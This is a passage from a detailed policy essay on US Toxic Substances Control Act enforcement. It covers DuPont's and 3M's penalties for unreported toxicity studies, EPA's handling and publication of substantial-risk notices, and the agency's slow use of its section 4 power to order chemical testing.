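| Every day, at one-thirtieth of the maximum | $6,127,917 |
| Only the last five years, at one-thirtieth | about $553,000 |
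| That the time limit had already run out | Nothing |

EPA calculated most of these figures itself, and the $553,000 combines two of its assumptions. The agency thought it would win on both the rate and the time limit. The Elementis ruling confirmed part of its position on the time limit, but it came ten years too late to help here.

The other violations were worth much less. Under its penalty policy, EPA valued the contaminated water at about $1 million, the permit violation at $312,300, the twelve residents' blood tests at $42,250 and the three rat studies at about $4.5 million. If the 1981 results count at one-thirtieth of the maximum, the total is about $12 million, excluding the blood tests on the ten other neighbours, for which EPA gave no figure. The $10.25 million penalty was close to what EPA could have expected if it had won on everything except the daily rate. Whether the settlement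 was a good one for EPA depends on how likely it was to win the full rate, but if it never asks a judge for that rate, it will keep settling cases on the assumption that it cannot get it.

The penalty was the largest EPA had ever obtained in an administrative case, and EPA (2005) said it sent "a strong message" to companies. It was more than ten times the largest previous penalty under section 8(e), the $1 million that several companies had paid in the audit program. It equaled a little over three hours of sales for DuPont, which had reported sales of $27 billion the year before. The company admitted no liability.

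The projects achieved less than EPA had hoped. DuPont was to spend $5 million finding out whether nine of its products broke down into PFOA, and $1.25 million on safer chemistry lessons in local schools. EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements* reports that an independent laboratory tried several times to characterise the chemicals for the product study but could not do it well enough. In December 2013, EPA agreed that DuPont could spend the remaining $1.5 million on laboratory instruments for two universities.

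### Further audits and a further fine

3M had also taken part in the 1991 program. In June 1999 it agreed to another audit, this time of its compliance with TSCA as a whole, and EPA again fixed the penalties in advance. Under EPA's *Consent Agreement and Final Order* (2006), the company paid for 244 violations, of which 234 were unreported studies under section 8(e). Five of these studies contained human data and cost $15,000 each, and the other 229 cost $6,000 each. The full penalty, which also covered new chemicals that 3M had made without notifying EPA first, came to $1,521,983. (EPA's *3M Company Settlement* (2006) gives $1,521,481, but the itemised amounts add up to the larger sum.)

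These penalties were the same as in 1991, although EPA had described the 1991 offer as one-time. The maximum penalty had since risen to $32,500 a day, so $6,000 was less than a fifth of the maximum for a single day.

According to the agreement, 3M told EPA in 1998 that several fluorochemicals were present in the blood of the general population and in wildlife. EPA then asked for everything 3M had on these chemicals, and during 2000 the company sent more than 1,300 studies. 3M reviewed them and classified 34 as reportable under section 8(e). It later added 26 more, all from after January 1992, when its part in the earlier program ended, and then another 174, many also from this later period. 3M had therefore built up a new backlog of reportable studies after searching its files for that program.

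3M neither admitted nor denied the violations, and EPA did not check whether any of the 234 studies had been reportable, so some may not have been. 3M also agreed to have ten violations count as part of its compliance record for five years, but none of them concerned section 8(e). In this respect the terms were more lenient than in 1991, when every study a company submitted counted as a prior offence.

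Some settlements covering other parts of TSCA also capped liability. After a 1998 complaint against Hewlett-Packard, the company agreed to audit its other sites, with its total liability limited to $600,000. The audit found enough violations that the company paid the full amount in 2001, according to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*.

DuPont settled again in December 2010. During the PFOA case, EPA had discovered that the company was using the wrong criteria to decide which toxicity studies to report. In 2006 DuPont turned over 176 studies on rats, and EPA concluded that DuPont should have submitted 57 of them earlier. The chemicals were candidates for products such as paints, sealants and water repellents. DuPont paid $3.3 million, or about $58,000 a study, nearly ten times what 3M had paid for most of its studies. The Center for Public Integrity quoted a DuPont spokesman acknowledging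 that the earlier case had led to this one. EPA's case file, *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company* (2010), groups the 176 studies by whether DuPont had designated them as section 8(e) notices or as "For Your Information".

### Whether the penalties deter

There is some evidence that the DuPont case deterred other companies from withholding information. EPA told its appeals board in 2005 that it had received significantly more section 8(e) notices and voluntary submissions since filing its first complaint against DuPont. It gave no numbers and had an interest in showing that the case had worked, but a rise is plausible because companies that interpreted the duty much as DuPont did had just learned that EPA would prosecute over it. The rise began well before anyone knew how large the fine would be, so the prosecution itself probably had more effect than the size of the fine.

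DuPont missed the deadline for reporting the twelve residents' blood tests despite a clear warning about two months earlier, when EPA had accused it of withholding blood tests.

A rough calculation illustrates why a fine alone may not be enough to make a company report. Suppose a study would cost a company $50 million in lawsuits and lost sales if it became public. If the company reports the study, it bears that cost for certain. If it keeps quiet, suppose there is a one in ten chance that someone finds the study, in which case the company bears the same $50 million plus a fine. With a fine of $16.5 million, which is what DuPont paid including the projects, keeping quiet costs $6.65 million on average. The fine would have to exceed $450 million before reporting became cheaper, or $50 million if the chance of discovery were one in two. Even the theoretical maximum fine for the 1981 blood results,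 $184 million, would be enough only if the chance of discovery were more than about one in five.

The delay makes this worse. DuPont paid more than 24 years after it should have reported, so few of the managers who decided not to report are likely to have borne any of the cost. At an interest rate of 5%, $16.5 million in 2005 was worth about $5 million in 1981.

Companies don't decide whether to report only by calculating costs, and thousands of notices have come from companies that nobody was investigating. Employees who run a company's reporting are personally liable, and many would report a clear hazard because it was right. Concealment can also bring costs besides the fine. In 2004 DuPont agreed to pay the residents up to $342 million, more than twenty times what it paid EPA, and it might have avoided some of that if the contamination had stopped earlier. But a possible liability of that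 size is also the strongest reason for a company to keep quiet if it expects its secret to last.

EPA is supposed to recover whatever a company gained by breaking the law, but its way of measuring that gain almost entirely missed the benefit of withholding a study. Filing a study costs very little, and a company that withholds one gains by continuing to sell the chemical and by putting off lawsuits. In the DuPont case, EPA decided that the gain was far smaller than the penalty and needed no separate charge. The 3M agreement shows that such calculations cover the savings from late filing. EPA estimated those savings for each new chemical that 3M had made without notice, and for eight chemicals they came to $52,983.

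The likelihood of discovery matters more than the size of the fine, and in these cases it depended little on EPA. Most of the PFOA evidence came out because the plant had contaminated the water of particular people, whose lawyer passed what he found to the agency. A chemical that slightly raises the rate of a common cancer across the whole country produces no such plaintiffs. Even when a lawsuit uncovers documents, they reach the regulator only if someone decides to send them.

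Audits with fixed penalties brought in far more studies than prosecution did, and for people exposed to a chemical, having the study matters more than how much the company paid for submitting it late. But a company that expects another such amnesty can wait for it, and in 3M's case waiting would have cost nothing extra per study. Amnesties also need some threat of prosecution to get companies to join, and EPA weakens that threat each time it settles for a small penalty.

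An earlier report might not have protected the residents of Lubeck right away. In 2002, EPA and DuPont set the level of PFOA that would require alternative drinking water at 150 parts per billion, far above anything in the samples that EPA's water complaint relied on. The level fell to 0.5 in 2006 as the science developed, and to 0.07 in 2017. So EPA would probably not have ordered clean water in 1984 or 1991 based on DuPont's samples. But it could have started up to twenty years sooner on the studies that later lowered the level.

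EPA can now discover violations at the same plant much sooner, for discharges that its water permit covers. The permit, which West Virginia issued in 2018, limits PFOA in the plant's wastewater and requires the operator to monitor it. When EPA took action in April 2023 against Chemours, which had taken over the permit from DuPont, it could allege breaches on specific dates up to the previous month, without help from a lawsuit. But a permit can require monitoring only of chemicals that a regulator already knows to be a problem, and in 1981 DuPont had evidence about PFOA that EPA did not.

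## What EPA does with the reports it receives

EPA waited almost twenty years for DuPont's blood results, but most notices come directly from the companies required to submit them. Section 8(e) requires a company to inform EPA's Administrator but does not require the Administrator to read the notice, act on it or publish it. EPA does these things largely by choice, with whatever staff are available.

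EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request* reports that the agency received 25,222 first notices between January 1977 and mid-December 2025, including those from the 1991 audit program. EPA prepared the document to renew the White House budget office's approval for collecting the notices. From 2022 to 2024, EPA received an average of 552 a year, compared with 343 in its previous estimate, and it did not explain the increase. About 35 companies a year sent them. According to EPA, large and medium-sized companies file nearly all notices because they can afford the toxicity tests that most notices describe.

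### From arrival to publication

Almost all notices now arrive through EPA's electronic filing system. The company in the earlier example, whose additive caused cleft palates in rats, would upload its study there and choose standard indexing terms so that EPA staff could identify the notice's subject without reading it all. If it wanted to keep any detail confidential, it would also have to supply a public version without that detail. EPA would acknowledge the notice, give it a case number and store it in the Chemical Information System, an internal archive. According to EPA (2022), risk assessors cleared to see confidential information can open an electronic notice immediately and a paper one within about two days.

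EPA then records the main facts of the study, including the species, dose, duration and effect, in another internal database. A screener judges how worrying the result looks, which helps EPA decide whether the chemical needs a fuller assessment and which other offices should know about it. The screener does not do a risk assessment or consider other toxicity data on the chemical or exposure information, so nobody at this stage would compare the cleft palates with the old paper that found them at ten times the dose.

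EPA expects an experienced employee to spend 7.1 hours on each electronic notice, including answering any questions about it. This adds up to about 3,960 hours a year, or two full-time jobs, and costs just under $500,000. EPA estimates that companies spend about 50 hours on each notice, seven times as long.

EPA can also write back to the company. On a page archived in 2012, EPA said it most often asked for the identity of the test substance, its uses, whether it was on the market, how people were exposed to it and what the company had done voluntarily to reduce the risk. These facts largely determine how much a toxic effect matters in practice, and companies can leave many of them out of their notices.

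Other parts of the chemicals office use the notices too. Reviewers of new chemicals often have no toxicity data, so they estimate a chemical's dangers from test results for similarly structured chemicals. EPA adds data from the notices to the software these reviewers use, so a notice about one chemical can lead to restrictions on another. For existing chemicals, EPA includes notices in the literature searches for its risk evaluations, and it has used them to decide when to order tests and when existing data made new tests unnecessary.

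EPA has also long published the notices, first in a database that the National Library of Medicine also carried, and since 2013 in ChemView, its public website for chemical information. ChemView omits anything that EPA treats as confidential. In fiscal years 2006 to 2009, companies claimed that the names of more than 40% of the chemicals they reported were secret, according to Common Dreams (2010).

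### What the notices have led to

EPA has published no count of how many notices led to a restriction, a test or a change by the company, and nobody else seems to have compiled one. The budget office asks each agency, on a form, how it has actually used the information it collects. EPA listed kinds of use, such as risk assessments, testing rules and public advisories about particular chemicals. It added that many companies had told it they responded to their own findings by warning workers and customers, relabelling products, changing how they made or handled a chemical, starting further studies or stopping production. It gave no numbers for any of these.

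The changes companies made may well be the notices' largest effect, because a company can warn its workers long before EPA finishes an assessment. But the evidence for these changes comes from what companies chose to tell EPA, and some would have made the same changes without a duty to report.

A complete count would be hard, since EPA usually weighs a notice together with other evidence and may use it years later for a different chemical. A partial count would be much easier, because every notice has a case number and EPA could record whether it led to a referral, a request for tests or a new restriction. Without such a record, it is impossible to tell whether seven hours per notice is too little or more than most deserve. Many notices contain very little. Some are short memos with preliminary results, often on substances that no one yet sells.

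EPA also appears to have fallen behind in learning from the notices. A notice filed after EPA has approved a chemical can show whether the restrictions were strict enough, or stricter than necessary. In 2025 the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, urged EPA to use the notices to evaluate its decisions on restricting new chemicals. EPA replied that it had "historically conducted this type of analysis" and planned to continue in the near future, which implies that it was not doing so at the time.

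The closest thing to a count of outcomes covers tests that companies ran under section 4. In 1991 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that EPA had received results for only 22 chemicals since 1976 and had assessed 13 of them. EPA had concluded that three were dangerous but regulated none, because it did not consider the risks significant or unreasonable. GAO also criticised EPA for having no criteria for when a risk called for regulation.

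These criteria matter because of section 4(f), the part of TSCA that comes closest to requiring EPA to act on the information it receives. If information indicates to the Administrator that a chemical may present a significant risk of serious or widespread harm to people, EPA generally has 180 days to start regulating or to publish a finding that the risk is not unreasonable. Whether this period starts depends on EPA's judgement of the information, so a notice that nobody has read is unlikely to start it.

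EPA can take years to use the notices it receives, as it did with GenX. DuPont introduced these PFAS chemicals to replace PFOA and sent EPA 16 notices about them between 2006 and 2013, reporting cancer and reproductive problems in laboratory animals. According to The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals*, the studies were in ChemView, yet EPA seemed unaware of them when the outlet first wrote about them in 2016. In October 2021 EPA relied largely on DuPont's notices in assessments that found GenX chemicals very toxic. By then GenX had contaminated the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina.

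The GenX notices led to an assessment, but EPA took about 15 years from the first notice to judge how toxic the chemicals were, even though the company had reported and the agency had published the studies. A count of outcomes would still record these notices as a success. Publication did help outsiders. In 2019 The Intercept searched ChemView and found notices on 40 other new PFAS compounds, whose effects in animals included convulsions and several cancers.

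### The halt in posting

EPA posted 481 notices on ChemView in 2017 and 569 in 2018. One employee did this work, mostly by hand. EPA did not replace the employee, who retired in December 2018, and posting almost stopped. By November 2021, when The Intercept reported the halt, EPA had posted one notice since the start of 2019. The next month, the agency said it had posted two and pointed out that the law did not require it to keep the website up to date, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Stops Posting ‘Critically Important’ Chemical Risk Data* (2021). Advocacy groups complained, as did businesses that used the notices in their own safety decisions.

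EPA was still receiving notices, and two of its scientists told The Intercept anonymously that they had counted at least 1,240. The public could get copies from EPA's Docket Center, but only by requesting them or visiting its reading room in Washington, which required an appointment for part of this time because of the pandemic.

The two scientists said EPA's own risk assessors could barely use the notices either. Staff had put them only in the Chemical Information System, which was hard to search, and not in the databases that assessors used most. One scientist called the system "a black hole" and said nobody checked whether a notice changed what EPA knew about a chemical. The other thought some assessments had probably reached the wrong conclusion as a result. EPA denied this, saying staff reviewed every notice for its "degree of concern" and routinely used the notices in assessments, but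 conceded that the system could be cumbersome.

EPA blamed the halt in posting on a lack of money and staff. Colleagues who might have taken over were busy publishing information about new chemicals, as a previous Administrator had promised a senator. The Intercept cited observers who suspected that chemical companies had pressed the Trump administration to stop the posting, but it produced no direct evidence. The staff shortage is the better explanation, since posting did not resume during President Joe Biden's first year either. EPA's priorities were also partly responsible. In 2019 the agency launched an online tool that lets companies follow their new chemicals through review. EPA denied moving money specifically from the notices to the tool, but acknowledged that it had put the tracking work first.

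Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that represents government whistleblowers, asked EPA in November 2021 for the missing notices and for records of who had decided to stop posting them. EPA did not respond, and PEER sued in early January 2022. PEER's *EPA Tunes Out Industry's Chemical Safety Alarms* (2022) noted that EPA used to share the notices with other federal agencies, including those responsible for public health and workplace safety. PEER alleged that those agencies had also lost access.

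TSCA does not require EPA to post the notices, so PEER could not sue EPA for failing to post them. It sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles people to government records they ask for. *PEER Files Suit against EPA Seeking TSCA Section 8(e) Reports* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2022) reports that PEER asked the court to order EPA to release the documents it had wrongly withheld. Even if PEER had won everything it asked for, EPA could have given it the files without adding them to ChemView.

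EPA resumed posting on 25 January, three weeks after the suit, and announced this on 3 February. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Resumes Posting Chemical Risk Data to Agency Website* (2022) noted the timing. EPA did not mention the suit and described the step as the start of an automated process. It had already told The Intercept that it planned to fix the problem as resources allowed, so the suit probably made it act sooner.

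That November EPA (2022) reported that it had published 3,900 notice records during the year, more than 3,300 of them from 2019 to 2021. The scientists had counted only 1,240 notices. Their figure works out at about 440 a year, in line with EPA's own yearly estimates, so EPA's count of records probably includes follow-up reports and other documents besides first notices. EPA also promised "near real-time" publication and said it would strive to post complete notices within a week. It had not yet posted all the notices it had received since 20 December 2021.

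### Whether the promise has held

Posting seems to have continued through the staff cuts of 2025 and 2026. EPA (2025) stated in October 2025 that non-confidential notices were being posted to ChemView automatically. In April 2026 the agency again directed the public there in the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). EPA has not published how long notices take to appear, and nobody seems to have measured this independently, so it is unclear whether the agency meets its one-week target. Automation has made another complete halt less likely, because posting no longer depends on one person. Notices with confidentiality claims are the most likely to be late, because staff have to review the justification for each claim.

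EPA did less well at reading the notices. In the same October 2025 announcement, it said that it had just cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 notices awaiting review and routing to the right offices. The backlog had grown over the previous four years, so for much of the time that EPA was promising to publish notices within a week, it was not keeping up with reading them. Assessors could look up a notice in the archive, but only if they knew it might be there.

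EPA flagged 920 of the backlogged notices, almost a third, as "high interest" and sent them to other parts of the agency. Some of those offices may have waited years for information they could have used. EPA credited the Trump administration with clearing the backlog, and most of those four years were under Biden, so the agency had a political reason to stress the backlog's size. Even so, the announcement fits what the two scientists said in 2021 much better than it fits EPA's denial.

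It is also unclear how carefully EPA read the 3,000 notices. At 7.1 hours each, one person would have needed about ten years to read them all. EPA did not say how many people worked on them or for how long, but if a small team finished within months, it must have spent far less time on each.

EPA says that it has since set up a group to improve the process, that about 65 people across the agency are now notified of notices on subjects such as PFAS and pesticides, and that staff whose work a notice may affect get automatic weekly e-mails. If the alerts work, they would solve much of the problem the scientists described. In its 2026 filing to the budget office, EPA wrote that it reviews all notices "shortly after receipt". It did not mention the backlog, and it counted all 25,222 notices as screened.

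EPA holds companies to a stricter standard than it has met itself. A manager cannot avoid the duty to notify EPA by leaving a report unopened, but EPA left notices unread for years without missing a deadline, because section 8(e) sets none for the agency.

EPA's handling of new chemicals during the same years suggests that a legal duty to publish substantial risk notices would help but would not be enough by itself. Section 5 requires EPA to publish a list of the new-chemical submissions it receives. In 2019, the year it stopped posting substantial risk notices, EPA began publishing new-chemical notices as they came in, and by late 2022 it generally did so within five days. But it started regular posting after a promise to a senator, and it left new-chemical notices from 2014 to 2019 unpublished until 2022 despite the duty to publish a list.

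Legal deadlines also add to the pressure on the staff who read the notices. GAO found in 2023 that EPA typically met the 90-day deadline for new-chemical reviews less than 10% of the time. A report on the agency's management challenges for fiscal 2026, summarised in Mondaq's *EPA’s FY 2026 Top Management Challenges Include Meeting Statutory Requirements*, estimated that the 2016 amendments had increased the work of reviewing new chemicals about fivefold. In mid-2026 Beveridge & Diamond reported that EPA was falling further behind its deadlines while congressional committees considered cutting its budget. If the chemicals office loses more people, it can delay reading substantial risk notices with less legal risk than delaying almost any of its other work.

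## The power to order chemical testing under section 4

Section 8(e) requires companies to report evidence of substantial risk to EPA, but it does not require them to run the studies that would produce that evidence. Because a company must report a bad result to its regulator, the reporting duty on its own gives companies a reason not to test. EPA's power to order testing under section 4 is the part of TSCA that could remove this incentive.

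### Why a company might prefer not to know

Many toxic harms take decades to appear, and a person who falls ill has to prove in court what caused the illness. Wagner (1997) argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that this rule in effect penalises safety research. The manufacturer is best placed to study its product, but it can generally avoid liability by doing no research, because neither the victims nor government programs are likely to do the work instead. Research that finds a hazard gives plaintiffs evidence against the manufacturer, and courts do not reliably protect even a manufacturer whose testing was exemplary.

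Some gaps in the evidence remain because the testing needed to fill them is impractical. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, an experimenter would need about six million rodents. Wagner objected that courts don't distinguish these unanswerable questions from ones a company could have answered at reasonable cost, and expect the plaintiff to answer both. Her argument is weaker for harms that appear soon after exposure, and for diseases so rare that they point to a single chemical, because victims can more easily prove what caused them.

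Some invented figures show how much more a company can lose by testing than by not testing. An untested additive has a one in twenty chance of causing serious harm, a study that would settle the question costs $300,000, and a bad result would cost the maker $50 million in lawsuits and lost sales. Running the study costs the company $2.8 million on average, which is the $300,000 plus a twentieth of $50 million. If it does not run the study, and outsiders have a one in ten chance of tracing any harm to the additive, it loses $250,000 on average. The liability may grow while the company waits, but it would have to reach $560 million before testing became cheaper. Without section 8(e), the company could run the study and keep a bad result to itself while it changed the formula. Stricter enforcement of the reporting duty removes that option, and so discourages testing unless someone can also compel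 it.

The evidence fits this account but does not prove it. Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. A 1998 EPA survey is stronger evidence because it covered chemicals whose sales could usually pay for basic tests. Companies made or imported each of the 2,863 chemicals in amounts above a million pounds a year. EPA looked for public data on six properties that countries had agreed were necessary for a first screening. It found all six for 7% of the chemicals and none for 43%, according to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005).

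But both figures include only the data that outsiders could find, and companies had run tests that they did not publish, as 3M's audit showed. Creager (2021) notes in *To Test or Not to Test*, a history of TSCA's testing provisions, that by the mid-1970s the industry already widely used quick new laboratory tests for genetic damage. Cost can also explain part of the gap. EPA officials told GAO that when EPA asked for tests, companies often dropped new chemicals with uncertain prospects because they might not earn back the expense.

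Wagner acknowledged that nobody seemed to have measured how liability rules affect testing for slow-acting harms. The legal scholar Albert Lin attributes the failure to test to the market, liability rules and chemical regulation together, which seems the safest reading. The case for a power to compel tests is the same whichever of these matters most, because the chemical goes untested whether a company is only saving money or avoiding evidence.

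*When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) proposed changing the liability rules that courts apply, so that companies must investigate the widespread harms they have chosen not to look into, as well as disclose what they know. In 1976, Congress had instead given a regulator the task of requiring companies to investigate.

### The bargain of 1976

The earliest draft of TSCA would have made companies test new chemicals before selling them. President Richard Nixon's Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory body, circulated it within the government in December 1970. According to Creager, lawyers at the Commerce Department, where industry had a strong voice, removed the requirement before the bill went to Congress two months later. Senator William Spong of Virginia put it back into the Senate's version. The Manufacturing Chemists Association, a trade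 group, objected that animal tests could delay a product by three or four years and cost $200,000. It also argued that indiscriminate testing would end smaller companies' role in innovation.

The House and Senate failed to agree on a bill in two successive Congresses. Then, in July 1975, news broke that the pesticide Kepone had poisoned dozens of workers at a factory in Virginia. The administration decided that some version had to pass, and industry worked out the details with Congress. Most of the concessions industry won concerned whether the law would require testing, who would do it and who would see the results. Supporters of the bill pointed out that cheap methods such as the Ames test now made it feasible to screen every chemical for long-term effects, but the final Act did not require companies to run even these tests. An industry lawyer who helped write the Act's provisions later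 called it "a failed statute".

The Act stated that companies should develop data on their chemicals' effects, but no company had to do so until EPA required it. EPA first had to find that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies produced it in substantial quantities and either it entered the environment in substantial quantities or people had significant or substantial exposure to it. EPA also had to find that existing data were insufficient to determine or predict the chemical's effects, and that testing was necessary to develop the data. It then had to propose a regulation, consider public comments and issue a final rule. If a company sued, EPA had to show that substantial evidence in the rulemaking record supported its findings.

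EPA could require testing of a chemical that "may present" a risk, without showing that it was likely to do harm. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington asked only for a "more-than-theoretical" basis for inferring exposure. EPA could also require testing based on production and exposure, without any evidence of harm. The legal scholar Mary Lyndon, whom Creager quotes, therefore overstated the standard when she called it a Catch-22 in which EPA had to prove that a chemical was probably harmful before it could demand the tests that would show harm.

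In practice, though, EPA did not have the information it needed to use the exposure route. It needed to know how many workers and consumers came into contact with a chemical, in what way and for how long, and where the chemical went after release. Industry representatives told GAO that EPA could use section 8 to collect whatever exposure data companies had. EPA officials answered that this meant writing a section 8 rule, which could take months or years, to justify a section 4 rule.

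By 2005 EPA had issued test rules for 185 of the 62,000 or so chemicals on its first Inventory, by GAO's count. Officials said a rule took between two and ten years to finish. GAO had reported in 1994 that issuing one cost EPA between $68,500 and $234,000, so requiring a test could cost the agency as much as running it might cost a company. Results also came in slowly. In 1990 GAO found that EPA had complete test data for only six chemicals and had not finished assessing those.

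The threat of a rule also produced some data that the count of rules leaves out. EPA formally decided not to require tests on about 250 other chemicals. In a number of these cases, companies or other organisations supplied the data EPA needed while it was still preparing a rule or negotiating an agreement.

### Agreements and volunteers

From 1979, EPA tried to avoid rulemaking by reaching voluntary testing agreements with companies. Some of these agreements covered chemicals designated for testing by the Interagency Testing Committee, a group of federal officials that Congress had created to tell EPA which chemicals most needed tests. In 1984 a federal court in New York ruled the practice unlawful. The court reasoned that by negotiating over a designated chemical, EPA had in effect conceded that it needed the data, and the Act then required it either to start a rulemaking or to publish its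 reasons for not doing so.

EPA responded in 1986 with "enforceable consent agreements". It announced each negotiation, opened the meetings to the public and gave interested parties four weeks to object to a draft. Testing usually began within a year, because EPA did not have to make the findings about risk or exposure. By 2005 it had signed agreements covering about 60 chemicals, but only with companies willing to negotiate. An agreement generally bound only the companies that signed it, and EPA's lawyers conceded in an internal memorandum that the agency's authority to make one was "not free from doubt".

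The largest data-gathering effort was voluntary. In 1998 EPA, industry and environmental groups launched the High Production Volume Challenge, in which companies "sponsored" chemicals made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year. Sponsors supplied a basic set of data on each chemical from existing studies, computer models or new tests. The program covered about 2,800 chemicals, roughly fifteen times as many as all of EPA's test rules combined.

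This is good evidence that companies will provide basic data when a whole industry agrees to do so, since no company then gives its competitors an advantage by going first. It is weaker evidence that voluntary programs can replace legal requirements. In 2005 more than 300 high-volume chemicals had no sponsor, and a year later GAO still put the number above 200. The public could not tell whether companies had left these chemicals out because they were unimportant or because they were worrying. The program also did not cover chemicals made in smaller amounts, and EPA had not yet settled how to rank the results.

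EPA had more leverage over new chemicals. Under section 5 it could restrict a chemical until the data existed, though it could not order a company to develop them. It issued orders for more than 1,200 of the 32,000 new chemicals that companies had submitted by 2005, requiring workplace controls, or toxicity tests once production reached a set volume. Companies withdrew more than 1,600 notices, sometimes after EPA indicated that it planned to require tests or restrict the chemical. A lack of data could therefore keep a new chemical off the market, while a company could go on selling an existing chemical because EPA could not act without data.

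The European Union adopted the approach Congress had dropped. Under a 2006 regulation, companies must register and supply information about each chemical they make or import in amounts of a tonne or more a year. While the regulation was still a proposal, GAO pointed out that EPA could use section 8 to demand copies of what US companies submitted abroad. Industry representatives said they would not object, but EPA had no strategy for doing so.

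### What the 2016 reform changed

The Lautenberg Act gave EPA a new power to order testing without a rulemaking or any warning to the company. It also wrote consent agreements into the statute, removing the doubt about their legal basis.

The 1976 grounds for testing remain in section 4(a)(1). Congress added others in section 4(a)(2), which requires EPA to show only that it needs the information for a listed purpose. The most important purposes are reviewing a new chemical and evaluating the risk of an existing one. EPA's *TSCA Section 4 Test Orders* lists the rest: implementing a restriction EPA has already imposed, meeting another federal agency's testing needs, checking chemicals made only for export and, within limits, choosing which chemicals to evaluate. This largely removes the old difficulty, because once EPA has begun a risk evaluation, a gap in the data is itself a ground for ordering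 tests.

Congress requires EPA to justify each order under section 4(a)(2) in a statement of need. EPA must identify the missing information, describe how it used the information it could reasonably obtain, explain any use of vertebrate animals, and say why it did not use a rule or a consent agreement. It must begin with screening tests or an assessment of existing information, unless what it already knows justifies going straight to more advanced tests.

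The restriction on animal testing applies to fish, birds and mammals. Before requiring a test on any of them, EPA must consider existing toxicity data and newer methods such as computer models and automated tests that check many chemicals at once for a particular biological effect. When choosing a test method, it must also consider cost and whether laboratories will be available.

A company that receives an order can run the tests or send EPA existing studies that it believes the agency has not considered. If EPA finds those studies good enough, it drops the testing requirement. EPA has accepted existing data in place of some tests on two chemicals used in flame retardants. An order can bring out studies that a company has kept in its files, including reassuring ones that section 8(e) does not cover.

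The 2016 reform still did not impose a general duty on manufacturers to test their chemicals for toxicity, and four years later more than 40,000 chemicals remained largely unanalysed (Undark, 2020). Orders shorten the procedure for requiring tests, but EPA still has to decide which gaps in the data matter and justify filling each one.

### Fifteen chemicals in ten years

In April 2026, EPA's *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders* contained 15 chemicals. The earliest order, in March 2020, required makers of a violet pigment to measure how well it dissolves and how much of it workers breathe in. In January 2021, EPA ordered tests on nine chemicals that it was evaluating, seven of them chlorinated compounds such as 1,2-dichloroethane. It ordered further tests on eight of the nine in March 2022 and later rescinded two of those orders. The other five chemicals on the list are PFAS.

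This is slower than the procedure that Congress meant to improve. EPA's rules covered 185 chemicals up to 2005, or six or seven a year, while its orders have covered one or two a year since 2016. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because many orders fill a particular gap in a risk evaluation that EPA must complete, and the list omits any tests that EPA obtained in other ways. Still, the slow pace suggests that rulemaking was only part of what held EPA back. The agency calls developing an order "complex and resource-intensive", and the same chemicals office also has to carry out the risk evaluations and review new chemicals.

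EPA tries to use its PFAS orders to learn about many chemicals from a few tests. There are far too many PFAS to test each one, so the National PFAS Testing Strategy of October 2021 sorts them into categories. EPA plans to test representative members of each category and use the results to judge the others. It began with human health effects in 24 categories. It issues these orders under section 4(a)(1), so it must still find that a chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or that production and exposure are large enough.

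In June 2022 EPA chose the first of the five, a chemical used in firefighting foam. Its test order starts with physical properties, such as the size of the particles the substance forms in air, and with how it dissolves in body fluids. Any inhalation studies on animals come later. EPA's January 2023 order on hexafluoropropylene oxide, a raw material for plastics, similarly starts with how the chemical reacts with water and affects airway cells, and leaves studies of reproduction and the nervous system to a second tier.

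Tiered testing uses fewer animals and costs less, but it takes time. *EPA Issues Third TSCA Test Order for PFAS*, in the National Law Review, reports that companies had 446 days to submit all the first-tier results under the third order. EPA would wait for those results before deciding which other tests it needed. A company could therefore sell the chemical for well over a year before the main toxicity studies began.

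Chemical Processing's *EPA Issues More PFAS Test Orders for Chemours, DuPont* (2024) reports that EPA issued the fifth order, on a PFAS used to make plastics, to five companies including Chemours, DuPont and Sumitomo on 9 October 2024. At the time, the National Law Review reported that ten PFAS orders a year were expected, at a projected total cost of $1,571,000. EPA had issued five in 28 months, and its list has no later ones. At that pace, issuing one order for each of the 24 categories would take more than a decade.

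The law firm Bergeson & Campbell was surprised that EPA chose the fifth chemical, because robust data on it already existed. The firm had also complained that the third order listed every test in the strategy, seemingly without regard to what existing data showed. The firm's clients in the chemical industry would rather not pay for tests, and a company with good data can submit them instead. But the complaint has some merit, since a regulator that can manage only a few orders a year should use them on the chemicals it knows least about. EPA has also lost in court over how it accounts for existing data.

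### A quail study in court

The D.C. Circuit's *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) arose from one of the March 2022 orders. The order concerned 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a liquid used to make other chemicals, which EPA had designated in December 2019 as a high priority for evaluation. EPA wanted to know whether long-term exposure harms reproduction in earthworms and birds. In the bird study, a laboratory would mix the chemical into the feed of northern bobwhite quail. EPA estimated the cost at $288,283, to be shared among seven companies. The companies formed a consortium under the Vinyl Institute, a trade association, which agreed to do both tests but challenged the quail study in court.

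The sum comes to about $41,000 per company, so the industry probably cared more about the precedent than the money. The American Chemistry Council, People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals and another group opposed to animal testing supported the challenge. The Environmental Defense Fund and the National Wildlife Federation backed EPA. On 5 July 2024 the court struck down the order and sent it back to the agency. The ruling was the first judicial opinion on the 2016 power, according to Bloomberg Law's *Industry Wins First Case Fighting EPA's Chemical Test Authority* (2024).

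The outcome depended on which documents counted as evidence. EPA had explained some of its reasoning in the order and in a 119-page public document on the scope of its evaluation. The rest was in internal spreadsheets and studies that the Vinyl Institute saw only after it had sued. The court held that EPA could rely only on what was public when it issued the order, and then considered six points.

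| Point in dispute | What EPA had made public | The court's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Need for new data | One study of chicken eggs, described; others only tabulated | Not enough: EPA had to identify the relevant studies and explain why results in mammals do not carry over to birds |
| Reason for testing on vertebrates | A statement that no alternative would work | Not enough: EPA had to show that it had considered alternatives and explain why it needed animals |
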